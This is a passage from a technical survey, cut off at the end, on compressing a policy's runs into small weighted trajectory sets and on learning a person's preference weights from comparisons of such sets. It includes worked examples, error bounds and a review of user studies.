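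The drawback is that step 3 always picks an extreme run, however rare. In the example of the drive that takes 30, 40, 60 or 120 minutes and averages 50, if the method starts from the 30-minute drive, it picks the 120-minute drive next. After one round, the weights are 78% on the 30-minute drive and 22% on the 120-minute drive. This is the same set as the exact one described earlier, which overstates the chance of missing the flight by more than a factor of two.

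Mirrokni and colleagues use *mirror descent*, which keeps a running record of the errors and at each step adds the run that best offsets them. All steps count equally, so a run chosen three times in 20 steps has a weight of 15%. If no return vector is longer than 1, the method needs 4/ε′² steps. Combettes and Pokutta note that mirror descent selects the same runs as Frank–Wolfe.

In their experiments, the savings depended heavily on the target mixture. They generated 501 random points with 500 coordinates each and looked for short lists of points whose weighted mixture came within 0.02 of the target. When the target used all 501 points, plain Frank–Wolfe needed 470 of them and the fully corrective version needed 368. When it used only 25 points, the two methods needed 43 and 25, respectively.

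No method can do much better in the worst case. Mirrokni and colleagues proved that any bound that doesn't depend on the number of objectives must grow at least as fast as 1/ε′². They also claimed, from a simple example with n points, that at least the smaller of 1/ε′² and n runs are necessary. Combettes and Pokutta found an error in the proof and corrected this lower bound to 1/(ε′² + 1/n).

The corrected figure is easy to check on a policy with 64 equally likely runs, each earning one point on a different objective and nothing on the rest. An exact set needs all 64 runs, but 40 are enough for an error of 0.1. The policy then appears to earn nothing on the other 24 objectives. *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017) likewise uses sampling without replacement to derive sharper bounds for lists that keep a large share of the original points.

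Any tolerance also weakens the protection for rare events. With an objective for crashes and a permitted error of 0.01, a set may leave out a crash that happens once in 1,000 runs.

### Matching the whole distribution

The methods so far are designed to preserve only the average. Others are designed to roughly preserve the whole distribution of runs, but allow some error in the average.

*Scenario reduction* comes from stochastic programming, a branch of optimisation that plans for uncertain futures, such as electricity demand. Planners start with many possible scenarios and want a few weighted ones that lead to similar decisions. They commonly measure the loss by a *transport distance*, which *Scenario Reduction for the Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problem* (2025) writes as a minimisation. In the notation used here, it is

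D = min Σ mᵢⱼ c(τᵢ, τⱼ), with Σⱼ mᵢⱼ = q(τᵢ), Σᵢ mᵢⱼ = pⱼ and all mᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Here mᵢⱼ is the probability moved from the original run τᵢ to the kept run τⱼ, and c is the penalty for moving one unit, such as the distance between the two runs' returns. *Scenario Reduction Revisited* (2017) distinguishes continuous reduction, where the reduced set may contain new scenarios, from discrete reduction, where it may contain only original ones. Only discrete reduction is certain to satisfy the support condition.

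Once a program has chosen which runs to keep, it gets the best weights by adding each discarded run's probability to that of the nearest kept run, a rule that *The energy distance for ensemble and scenario reduction* (2020) takes from Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch (2003). Choosing the runs is harder, and *Stable optimisation-based scenario generation via game theoretic approach* (2023) describes two common shortcuts. Forward selection adds the most useful run at each step, while backward selection starts with all the runs and removes the least useful one at each step.

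The drive with four durations has only six pairs to check. When transport distance is based on the difference in minutes, the best pair is 40 minutes at 90% and two hours at 10%, with a distance of 6. This pair gives an average of 48 minutes instead of 50, but the correct chance of missing the flight. Changing the weights to 87.5% and 12.5% makes the average exact but raises the distance to 7.

The transport distance limits the error in the average. If transport is measured by the distance between return vectors, the average of the kept runs is within D of V, because moving probability cannot shift the average further than the probability is moved. For a non-linear utility u that changes by at most L for each unit of distance, the average utility is off by at most L × D. Missing a flight changes utility suddenly, so this guarantee doesn't cover it, and the correct 10% above was partly luck.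 If the probabilities had been 1% for the two-hour drive and 29% for the 60-minute drive, the method would have kept the 40-minute and 60-minute drives.

Giving each discarded run's probability to the nearest kept run can also produce lopsided weights. In an example from *The energy distance for ensemble and scenario reduction*, the transport method reduces four equally likely trajectories to two and gives one of them 75% of the weight. The paper argues for the *energy distance* instead, which compares the average distance between a run of the policy and a run of the set with the average distances within each group.

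*Kernel methods* make the same kind of comparison using a similarity score, or kernel, instead of a distance. They aim for a small *maximum mean discrepancy*. Its square is the average similarity between two runs of the policy, plus the average similarity between two runs in the set, minus twice the average similarity between a run of the policy and a run in the set. *Kernel herding* adds one run at a time, favoring runs that are similar to the policy's runs in general but different from those already in the set. *Generalized Kernel Thinning* (2021) lists it among the alternatives to its own method.

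*Kernel thinning* starts with a sample of n runs, repeatedly splits it into halves that are as alike as possible, and keeps about √n runs with equal weights, so a sample of 10,000 would shrink to about 100. *Kernel Thinning* (2021) reports experiments in which the discrepancy fell significantly faster with n than it does for √n independent draws. These experiments used bell-shaped distributions and mixtures of them, with up to 100 dimensions, rather than the runs of a policy. With equal weights, each of 100 runs counts for 1%, so a crash that happens once in 1,000 runs would be either missing or at least ten times too frequent.

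The discrepancy bounds the error only for averages of functions in the kernel's function space. For the popular Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off along a bell curve, that space does not include the return. Adding the inner product of the two return vectors to the kernel ensures that the distance between the set's average return and V is at most the discrepancy.

A short list can also match the average exactly and approximate the rest. *Coreset selection for the Sinkhorn divergence and generic smooth divergences* (2025) splits the kernel into a part that the list matches exactly and a remainder. Under a mild condition, the squared discrepancy from the full sample is at most four times the remainder's average value when a run is compared with itself. The exact part could contain the k returns and the patterns that account for most of the similarity between runs. Each added pattern,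 like each added objective, raises the limit on the list's length by one.

| Method | Runs shown | What it preserves | What it needs | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | ln(2k/δ)/(2ε′²), such as 958 | All averages, approximately | A simulator | Small samples miss rare events |
| Exact set from the model | At most k + 1 | The average return, exactly | Known probabilities and a list of states | Can misstate anything outside the objectives |
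| Sampling, then compressing | At most k + 1 | The sample's average return, exactly | A simulator and many runs | Sampling error, plus the failure of exact sets |
| Frank–Wolfe or mirror descent | Of order 1/r² for a root-mean-square error of r | The average return, approximately | V or a sample average, and a way to find the furthest run | Picks extreme runs, and the error can fall on one objective |
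| Scenario reduction | As many as the builder chooses | The distribution, approximately, and the average to within D | A list of runs and a distance between them | Shifts the average and can drop rare events |
| Kernel thinning | About √n of n | Averages of functions that suit the kernel | A sample and a kernel | Equal weights cannot show rare events correctly |

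## Learning a person's preferences from comparisons of sets

A program that can build small sets must still choose which policies to compare and how to interpret the answers. It needs to learn enough about the person's hidden preference vector w to compute the policy they would value most, using as few comparison queries as possible.

### What each kind of choice can reveal

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what a learner could discover from unlimited answers. In their model, a hidden reward function scores every step of a run, a discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and a person judges a run by its discounted total, the return. For each kind of question, they asked which changes to the rewards would leave every answer the same, because no amount of data can rule those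 changes out.

Some changes to the reward don't affect comparisons of complete runs. Nobody can learn the reward for a move that no run includes. *Potential shaping*, which gives each state s a number F(s) and adds γF(s′) − F(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, can also go unnoticed. Along a run, these additions cancel except for −F(s₀), so if all starting states have the same F, every return shifts by the same constant.

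The kind of question asked determines what else can't be learned about a person's preferences. Error-free choices between single runs reveal only how the runs rank by return. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes that ranking, and many other changes may preserve it too. Skalse and colleagues conclude that these choices are not enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance.

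Oddly, a person who makes mistakes can reveal more. If the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the probability P of choosing the first run determines the difference between the two returns:

G₁ − G₂ = ln(P / (1 − P)) / β,

where β says how reliably the person picks the better run. With β known, the learner can recover the returns up to a constant. Besides many answers to the same question, this requires the mistakes to have exactly this form. Someone who picks the worse run 10% of the time, however large the difference, still reveals only the order.

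A person's choices between *lotteries* over runs, which assign each run a probability, reveal the returns up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, even if the person makes no mistakes. Skalse and colleagues derive this from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under that theorem, a person whose choices between lotteries are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the average of some utility function, which is unique up to the same two changes.

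The theorem also suggests a way to measure utility. We can set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. The utility of a third outcome is then the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. For the GOOD, BAD and MEDIOCRE runs described earlier, p is 40% for one person and 60% for the other.

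A weighted set of trajectories is a lottery over those trajectories if the person treats the weights as probabilities. The person's comparisons of sets can therefore reveal how much more they value one policy than another.

### Comparing two collections of runs

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a related question that they call *policy comparison feedback*. An expert watches runs by two other agents, such as videos of two people driving, and says whose behaviour is better. Lazzati and Metelli present this as new, although Shao and colleagues had proposed comparing policies two years earlier.

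Under the linear model, each answer gives an inequality. If the person values policy 2 at least as much as policy 1, then ⟨w, V₂ − V₁⟩ ≥ 0. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form the *feasible set*. Lazzati and Metelli use this set to estimate how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. They compute the smallest and largest strengths that weights in the set can give and report the midpoint, which minimises the worst possible error.

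In their simulation, a few arbitrary answers revealed little about a person's preferences. A simulated person called Alice values three items on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and her true preference for one driving policy over another is 0.39. The learner received six randomly generated pieces of feedback: one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons. Given this feedback, her preference could still lie anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner could not tell which policy she preferred. The midpoint estimate was 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82.

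Their method also has to estimate each policy from its recorded runs. The number of runs that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the fifth power of the horizon, and halving the permitted error quadruples that number. When the transition probabilities are known, an exact weighted set avoids this sampling. An algorithm that chooses each question based on earlier answers can also narrow the range of possible preferences much faster than random feedback.

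### The algorithm step by step

Shao and colleagues give such an algorithm. It uses the *dimension* d of the policies' value vectors, which is the largest number of them that are linearly independent. This number is at most k, the number of objectives. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each objective, compute the policy that maximises it and ignores the others. Ask the person to compare these k specialists one after another, keeping the current favourite unless the newcomer wins. The last favourite is the *benchmark policy* π₁.
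2. Find further policies π₂, …, π_d whose value vectors, together with V₁, are linearly independent. This step needs no questions.
3. For each of these policies, find the ratio αᵢ between its personal value and the benchmark's, by comparing them at different mixtures with the do-nothing policy π₀.
4. Solve a system of linear equations for the weights.
5. Use the weights to combine the rewards into one number, and compute the best policy for it with an ordinary planner.

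The benchmark must have a reasonable value to the person, because the search in step 3 measures values only to within about ε, the smallest difference the person can detect, and ratios to a benchmark worth almost nothing would be meaningless. Let v* be the personal value of the best possible policy, which is a sum of k parts, one for each objective. Each specialist does at least as well as the best policy on its own objective, so at least one specialist is worth v*/k or more. Answers of "indistinguishable" can leave the benchmark's value at most ε below that of the best specialist. If ε is no more than v*/(2k), the benchmark is therefore worth at least v*/(2k), and no ratio can exceed 2k.

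Using the other specialists in step 2 can fail because their value vectors can be linearly dependent. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a single decision offers four actions that earn (8, 4, 2), (1, 2, 3), (7.08, 4.17, 2.92) and (1, 3, 2). The first three are the specialists. The third vector is 5/6 of the first plus 5/12 of the second, so the person's value for it follows from the other two, and asking about it reveals nothing new. The fourth action isn't the best on any objective, but asking about it provides the missing information.

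The algorithm therefore finds a set of directions that are orthogonal to one another and to all the value vectors found so far. For each direction ρ, it computes the policies that maximise and minimise ⟨ρ, V⟩. It keeps the policy with the largest absolute value of ⟨ρ, V⟩ across all these directions. If that value is zero, the existing value vectors span all the others.

In step 3, the algorithm tests a trial ratio α. If α is at most 1, the person compares πᵢ with the mixture απ₁ + (1 − α)π₀, which is worth α times as much as π₁. If α is above 1, the person compares π₁ with a mixture that follows πᵢ with probability 1/α. Each answer shows whether α is too high or too low, so the algorithm halves the remaining interval and repeats until the person answers "indistinguishable".

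The ratios then give d equations for an unknown vector x:

⟨x, V₁⟩ = 1, and ⟨x, αᵢV₁ − Vᵢ⟩ = 0 for i = 2, …, d.

If the ratios are exact, x ranks all policies in the same order as w. If d is smaller than k, the equations have several solutions, but any given policy has the same value under all of them.

### A case with two objectives

Suppose the person has w = (3, 1) and the robot's specialists in speed and safety have value vectors (8, 0) and (0, 8). The specialists are worth 24 and 8 to this person, who picks the speed specialist as the benchmark. The safety specialist's value vector has the largest component at right angles to (8, 0), so that specialist becomes π₂. The true ratio of its worth to the benchmark's is 8/24 = 1/3.

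With k = 2, the search starts at a trial ratio of 4 and an interval from 0 to 8. If the person can detect differences of more than 0.1, the questions are:

| Trial ratio | Worth of π₁ or its mixture | Worth of π₂ or its mixture | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 2 | Too high |
| 2 | 24 | 4 | Too high |
| 1 | 24 | 8 | Too high |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | Too high |
| 0.25 | 6 | 8 | Too low |
| 0.375 | 9 | 8 | Too high |
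| 0.3125 | 7.5 | 8 | Too low |
| 0.3438 | 8.25 | 8 | Too high |
| 0.3281 | 7.875 | 8 | Too low |
| 0.3359 | 8.0625 | 8 | Indistinguishable |

Repeated halving approaches 1/3 without ever reaching it exactly. With a ratio of exactly 1/3, the equations are

8x₁ = 1 and (8/3)x₁ − 8x₂ = 0,

so x = (1/8, 1/24), and the weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. With the ratio that the search found, they are 2.98 to 1. Only the proportions are recoverable: x is w divided by 24, and nothing in the answers reveals the 24.

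The first three questions add no information here, since the person has already said they prefer the speed specialist. The third repeats that comparison. A program could skip all three whenever π₂ is one of the specialists from step 1.

A less discerning person, with ε = 1, would stop the search at 0.375, giving weights of 2.67 to 1. Suppose the robot also has a policy worth (7, 2.8). With these weights, the planner prefers it to (8, 0), although its true value is 23.8 and that of (8, 0) is 24. The weights are off by 11%, but the person loses less than 1% of the value.

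### Showing the mixtures as sets

The person can answer all these questions from weighted trajectory sets. For questions about mixtures, the program joins the sets and compresses the result, as described earlier. Suppose the set for the speed specialist has three runs, which earn (10, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 0), with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%. For the trial ratio of 0.25, adding the run in which the robot stays at the depot makes four runs, one more than the limit. C4 can remove a run in several ways, depending on which solution of its equations the solver returns.

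| Run | Return | Before compression | If the 8-point run drops out | If the 4-point run drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 0) | 12.5% | 16.7% | 15% |
| Moderate | (8, 0) | 6.25% | – | 6.25% |
| Slow | (4, 0) | 6.25% | 8.3% | – |
| Stays at the depot | (0, 0) | 75% | 75% | 78.75% |

All three versions average (2, 0), but people find it confusing when different runs disappear from one question to the next. The program could leave the extra run in and show k + 2 runs, so that the runs stay the same throughout the search and only their weights change.

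Those changes become small. In the last three questions of the example, the speed specialist's total weight is 34.4%, 32.8% and 33.6%, and the search relies on the person noticing the difference. The section on how people read the weights covers the evidence on this.

The program can prepare nearly all of this in advance. Steps 2 to 5 depend on the user only through the benchmark and the ratios, and there are only k possible benchmarks. A service with many users therefore needs to compute at most k lists of policies, with their sets, and can reuse them for everyone. For each new user, it then only has to ask the questions and do one final round of planning.

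### How many questions, and how good the result

The algorithm needs on the order of k log(k/ε) comparison queries. Choosing the benchmark takes k − 1 queries, and finding each of the d − 1 ratios takes a logarithmic number. For the 11 traffic measures from Amsterdam, with a benchmark worth 24 and ε = 0.1, each ratio takes at most 14 queries. If d is also 11, the total is at most 150. That is efficient for a learning algorithm, but each query could show 24 runs, so the person might have to look at 3,600 runs, many repeated.

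The guarantee for the final policy is weaker. The *loss* is the difference between v* and the personal value of the policy that the algorithm returns. In their main theorem, Shao and colleagues bound it by

O((√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) ε^(1/3)).

The proof in the appendix ends with an exponent of d + 16/3 instead, which would raise the bound by a factor of about 2.7 for 11 objectives. With either exponent, the bound grows exponentially with d. For k = d = 11, the factor in front of ε^(1/3) is about 9 billion even with the smaller exponent.

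The exponential factor arises when some policies hardly differ in one direction. Suppose three policies have value vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.01), and the person's weight on the first objective is 1. The search can learn the third weight only from the difference between the first and third policies, so an error of 0.05 in the ratio becomes an error of 5 in the weight. The algorithm chose the third policy because its value vector extends furthest in that direction, so this error can change the estimated value of any policy by only about 0.05. But errors can pass from one equation to the next, and the proof allows them to grow by a factor of √k + 1 each time.

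A variant of the algorithm avoids this by ignoring such directions. It stops adding policies once none reaches further than a cutoff of k^(5/3) ε^(1/3) in a new direction, and it uses the shortest weight vector that satisfies the remaining equations. The bound is then

O(k^(13/6) ε^(1/3)),

where the factor for 11 objectives is about 180. To set the cutoff, the program needs to know ε. It can estimate ε by comparing the benchmark with slightly diluted versions of itself. A person with w = (3, 1) and ε = 1 would stop noticing the dilution when the do-nothing policy had a share of about 4%, since 4% of 24 is roughly 1.

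Both bounds depend on the cube root of ε, so to make either one ten times smaller, the person would have to detect differences a thousand times smaller. Asking more questions does not help, because the search stops at the limit of what the person can detect.

The notation also omits a factor that appears in both proofs, (kH²‖w‖²/v*)^(2/3), where ‖w‖ is the length of the preference vector. For the example above with a horizon of 10, this factor is about 19. If any remaining constant is 1, the variant's bound for ε = 0.1 is a loss of about 40 points, which exceeds the best policy's value of 24. Guaranteeing a loss of at most one point would require ε to be below two millionths.

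The actual loss can be far smaller. In the two-objective example, an error in the ratio changes the estimated value of every policy in the same direction and by at most ε, so the loss cannot exceed ε. Shao and colleagues analyse a three-objective example in which the estimated values are off by less than 2.5ε, even when the weights are very inaccurate. They do not determine whether the cube root is necessary. If the loss were proportional to ε in general, reducing the bound tenfold would require only tenfold finer discrimination.

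### What the search measures if people dislike risk

The algorithm assumes that a 25% chance of a delivery worth 24 is worth 6. People who dislike risk would value it at less than 6. Suppose every run of the speed specialist earns (8, 0), every run of the safety specialist earns (0, 8), and the person's utility is the square root of a run's worth. They are indifferent when α√24 = √8, which gives α = 0.58 instead of 0.33. The algorithm therefore estimates that they weight speed only 1.7 times as much as safety.

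With those weights, a policy that earns (5, 6) every time scores higher than the speed specialist. But this person values that policy at 21 and the speed specialist at 24. Both outcomes are certain, so even someone who dislikes risk should choose the speed specialist. The error comes from treating the person's caution about gambles as concern about safety.

Shao and colleagues suggest using the same method to find someone's ideal coffee, with water in place of the do-nothing policy. This would assume that coffee diluted to half strength is exactly half as good, which few people think is true.

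### Whether doing nothing is worth zero

The do-nothing policy fixes the zero point of the utility scale. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, adding the same constant to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged, so a ratio of two utilities has no meaning unless the zero is known. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that finding a do-nothing policy takes knowledge of the domain. Their examples are staying put instead of commuting, refusing to play a game of chess, and a chatbot giving no answer.

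A customer may value a parcel that never leaves the depot below zero, say at −8. They are then indifferent when 24α − 8(1 − α) = 8, which gives α = 0.5, and the algorithm returns weights of 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

Objectives such as cost cause a different problem. Because the model requires non-negative rewards, a designer might score a journey by how much of a budget it leaves unspent. A traveller who stays at home spends nothing and so gets the highest possible score rather than zero.

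A reference policy with any known value vector could replace doing nothing. Suppose it earns (1, 1), which is worth 4 to the person with w = (3, 1). They are indifferent between the safety specialist and a mixture that follows the speed specialist 20% of the time and the reference policy otherwise, since 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 4 = 8. The corresponding equation is

⟨x, (0, 8) − 0.2 × (8, 0) − 0.8 × (1, 1)⟩ = 0,

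which again gives weights of 3 to 1. The program would have to find out which of the three policies the person ranks in the middle, and compare that one with mixtures of the other two. The error bounds of Shao and colleagues do not cover this version, but it would avoid asking customers to imagine a robot that usually stays at the depot.

### Errors in the model and in the sets

The algorithm also assumes known transition probabilities. With weighted sets, errors in these probabilities are less of a problem for learning preferences. Suppose a learned model wrongly gives the safety specialist a value vector of (0, 10) instead of (0, 8). The person sees a set that averages (0, 10) and values it at 10, and the program uses the same vector in its equations, so the weights still come out as 3 to 1. The error affects only the final planning. If the person answered from experience of the real robot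 instead, the answers would reflect (0, 8) while the program still used (0, 10), and the weights would come out as 3.75 to 1.

This assumes that the person responds only to the weighted average, as in Shao and colleagues' model. Suppose the person instead deducts 8 extra points whenever the robot stays at the depot. In the table of compressed mixtures, the weight on staying is 75% in one version and 78.75% in another, so this person would score the two versions 0.3 points apart. With ε = 0.1, that difference can change an answer.

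### When people make mistakes

Shao and colleagues state that they assume noiseless answers, and their search has no protection against mistakes. Suppose that in the example the person answers the fourth question wrongly and says they prefer the safety specialist, worth 8, to half of the speed specialist, worth 12. The search now covers only ratios between 0.5 and 1. The person correctly rejects each one, so the interval shrinks towards 0.5. The mixture there is still worth 12, so the person never answers "indistinguishable" and the algorithm as written never stops. A limit on the number of questions would end the search with weights of about 2 to 1.

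Such mistakes would be common in a long session. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed for their contractors, about 5% are wrong. The chance of ten correct answers in a row is then 60%, and the chance of 150 in a row is less than one in 2,000.

In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the person answers the fourth question wrongly 1.8% of the time. When two options differ by just 0.1, the person picks the better one 52.5% of the time, and the question must be repeated about 1,100 times for the majority answer to be right with 95% probability. That figure assumes that repeated answers are independent, but someone who sees the same question again may just remember what they said. The logarithmic number of questions therefore depends heavily on the assumption of noiseless answers.

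*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) accounts for raters' mistakes with two numbers. β measures how consistently a rater chooses the run that scores higher by their own standards, and λ measures how well the rater knows the true weights. The rater's own idea of each weight is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1/λ, so for true weights of (3, 1) and λ = 2, each weight is typically off by about 0.5. Shao and colleagues don't need a parameter like λ, because they define the best policy as the one that suits the person's own weights.

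The algorithm of Agnihotri and colleagues keeps a probability distribution over the unknown weights and another over the unknown transition probabilities. It starts from existing comparisons and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw two complete guesses from the distributions.
2. Compute the best policy for each guess.
3. Run each policy once and ask the rater which run is better.
4. Update both distributions.

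If the algorithm's guesses about the person's preferences still conflict, the two runs are likely to differ in ways that matter, so the questions tend to focus on what is still uncertain. At the end, the algorithm returns the best policy for the most probable guess.

Each question shows only two runs, and the algorithm doesn't need a known model or a do-nothing policy. It can learn from single runs because it assumes the person's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the answers reveal the size of a difference as well as its direction. It needs many more answers than the search by Shao and colleagues, but that search's accuracy is limited by ε. The bound on the algorithm's loss shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of questions, so making the bound ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many questions. A practical system might combine the two by asking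 about weighted sets and using a probability distribution to interpret the answers.

### When a person cannot choose

Someone may also decline to choose because each option is better in a different way. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) therefore allow four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. They argue that "incomparable" is a reasonable answer when objectives such as speed and safety conflict, and that the learner can use it to find where the conflict lies.

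Shao and colleagues allow only one answer for both cases, "indistinguishable", which their algorithm interprets as "equally valuable". This is risky because they design their questions to create conflicts. In the example, every question compares an option that offers only speed with one that offers only safety. If the person cannot choose in the first question, the algorithm accepts the trial ratio of 4 and returns weights of 1 to 4, although the person cares three times as much about speed as about safety.

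The model that Drago and colleagues propose gives an idea of how likely this is. It starts from the vector of utility differences δ, with one entry for each objective, and gives each answer a score:

- The score for preferring the first option is half the sum of the entries, and for preferring the second it is minus that amount.
- The score for "equally good" is a constant a.
- The score for "incomparable" is g√k times the standard deviation of the entries, plus a constant b. The number g measures how sensitive the person is to conflict.

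The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. The model is for single runs, but suppose it also applies to the average values in the example, with g = 0.5 and with a and b close to zero. In the first question, the speed specialist is ahead by 24 on speed and behind by 2 on safety, so the two main scores are 11 for preferring it and 9.2 for "incomparable". The person declines to choose 14% of the time in the first question, 47% in the second and 96% in the third. The search therefore has a 98% chance of stopping within three questions, with speed weighted no higher than safety.

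A separate button for "I can't compare these" would prevent the algorithm from treating that answer as a tie, but making use of the answer is harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats all four answers sensibly has a convex loss function for every answer. A program that fits such a model to data may therefore stop at weights that are not the best fit. Their method also has a different goal, which is to learn a separate reward for each objective. A planner can use these rewards to find the policies that no other policy beats on every objective, but the person still has to choose among them.

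## How well people judge agents from example trajectories

Every method so far requires a person to compare two weighted sets and tell which policy they value more. No published study appears to have tested whether people can do this, and Shao and colleagues report no experiment. In the closest studies, people judged single runs, unweighted groups of runs or summaries of a few typical runs. Several of these studies had 20 participants or fewer, and most did not measure whether people could pick the better policy.

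### Frequent plans shown with their likelihoods

The closest test is in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025), which aims to explain teams of robots in which each robot follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings. The program runs the team 100 times and summarizes each run as a plan of which robots did which tasks and in what order. It then shows the three most frequent plans, each with its share of the runs. For comparison, a second display has a separate flowchart for each robot, with that robot's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted.

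Twenty people, recruited through university mailing lists, used both displays and answered six questions with each. They had to say whether certain robots could do a task, which robots were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. On average, they answered 4.25 of the six questions correctly with the plans and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a statistically significant difference. Participants learned their scores before rating the displays, but they rated the plans significantly higher on only one of seven measures, completeness. Asking people whether they understand a display is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

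The plans resemble a weighted trajectory set because they show a few complete runs, each with a number. But the numbers are real frequencies, so participants who read them as probabilities were right. The display also included a table of tasks and a list of ordering rules, so the likelihoods may not explain the better scores. Participants were not asked which of two policies was better.

Selecting by frequency also stops working when runs vary a lot. In the largest search-and-rescue problem, with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different plans, so any three plans would cover 3% of the runs.

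### Comparing groups of robot runs

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare groups of runs directly. They trained a neural network to steer a simulated household robot that searches for an object. One of the network's inputs is a preference vector, which gives a weight to each of five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. Changing these weights changes the robot's behaviour without retraining the network.

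To estimate someone's weights, the program shows them two groups of M runs, and they pick the group they prefer. According to the main text, all the runs in a group come from the same weights. In the appendix, however, the program splits the possible weights into two regions and draws the weights for each group's runs at random from one region, so a group could mix runs from several policies. After the person picks a group, the program discards the region that produced the other one.

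Hwang and colleagues compared this with ordinary questions about single pairs of runs.

| Format | Questions | Runs shown | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| Single pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 | not tested |

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the estimated weights and weights chosen by experts, so 1 means the proportions match exactly. For the win rate, the researchers used the estimated weights to produce a run for each of five scenarios, such as searching quietly at midnight. Participants saw a scenario and two runs, one of which was made for that scenario, and chose the run that fitted better. Guessing would give a win rate of 50%.

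The paper's claim that group comparison is 17.8% more effective is based on the ratio of two win rates, 65.0% and 55.2%. The difference between them is 9.8 percentage points. The table of win rates doesn't include the number of participants or a margin of error.

The similarity of 0.36 after fifty answers about single pairs is also suspiciously low. In the worked examples that Hwang and colleagues give to a language model for the same task, a typical weight vector has 0.6 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others. If the experts' weights looked like this, a program that asked no questions and weighted all five objectives equally would reach 0.71. This suggests a problem with the choice of pairs or with the method of estimating weights from them. The estimation method also differed between the formats. For single pairs, the program looked for the weights that made the answers most probable,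 and for groups it also ruled out regions of possible weights. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of seeing several runs at once.

The groups are unweighted, and nobody matched their averages to a value vector. Even if both runs in a group come from one policy, they are a sample of only two, so the standard deviation of their average can be as high as 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

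The way people combine several runs into one judgement also matters. Hwang and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that a person pairs up the runs and prefers the group that wins more than a set share of the pairings, which is the win-counting rule described earlier. They calculate that with a share of two-thirds, five runs per group keep the risk of preferring the wrong group below 5%. But someone who judged weighted sets by this rule could pick the worse policy, however accurate the sets were.

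Results from a smaller experiment also favour groups, but only weakly. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work spent 21 minutes giving feedback with a groupwise tool and 21 minutes with a pairwise one. Policies trained on the groupwise feedback earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained on the pairwise feedback. The groupwise tool produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the tools were equally good, there would be a 17% chance of it doing so in seven or more. The researchers do not claim statistical significance.

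### Judging the runs themselves

To judge a set, a person first has to judge the runs in it, and these judgements can be inconsistent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined feedback that 50 evaluators gave while watching agents in three tasks. It compared nearly identical stretches of behaviour at least 100 time steps apart and found that people had rated them very differently. Some of this variation may come from rating in real time, since a slow reaction attaches a score to the wrong moment. People who compare finished runs do not have that problem.

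Averaging over a set removes some of this noise, depending on the weights. If someone misjudges the worth of each run by an independent random amount with standard deviation s, the error in the weighted average has standard deviation

s √(Σ pᵢ²).

Weighting four runs at 25% each halves the error compared with judging a single run. Weighting one run at 85% and the other three at 5% each reduces it by only about 15%, because the result depends mostly on how the person judges the first run.

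In one small study, people did somewhat better than chance at linking runs to an agent's decisions. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) repeated an earlier study of a method that credits an agent's decision to particular runs in its training data. For each of two decisions, 20 people, most of them with a technical education, saw four runs, two of which the method had credited. Asked to name the run that best explained the decision, about 72.5% chose a credited run, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers consider the sample too small to show that people can identify the right runs.

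### Selecting important moments

Instead of typical runs, a program can show the moments that matter most. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers more than 250 papers and lists summaries as one of four ways to explain a policy. An early example is HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, describe it as selecting the states with the greatest potential effect on future rewards. The usual measure of a state's importance is

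I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where both the maximum and the minimum are over the available actions, and Q(s, a) is, as before, the average return after taking action a in state s.

Suppose one delivery in ten takes a robot over a level crossing. If waiting for the train leads to a delivery worth 8 points and driving on leads to one worth 0, the importance of that state is 8. On an ordinary street, where a wrong turn loses one point, the importance is 1. A summary of the five most important moments would therefore show five crossings. A customer could learn from it whether the robot waits for trains, which is worth knowing, but would learn little about its average delivery.

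| | Ordinary delivery (90%) | Delivery over the crossing (10%) | Average | Deliveries in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 12 | 8 | 11.6 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 |
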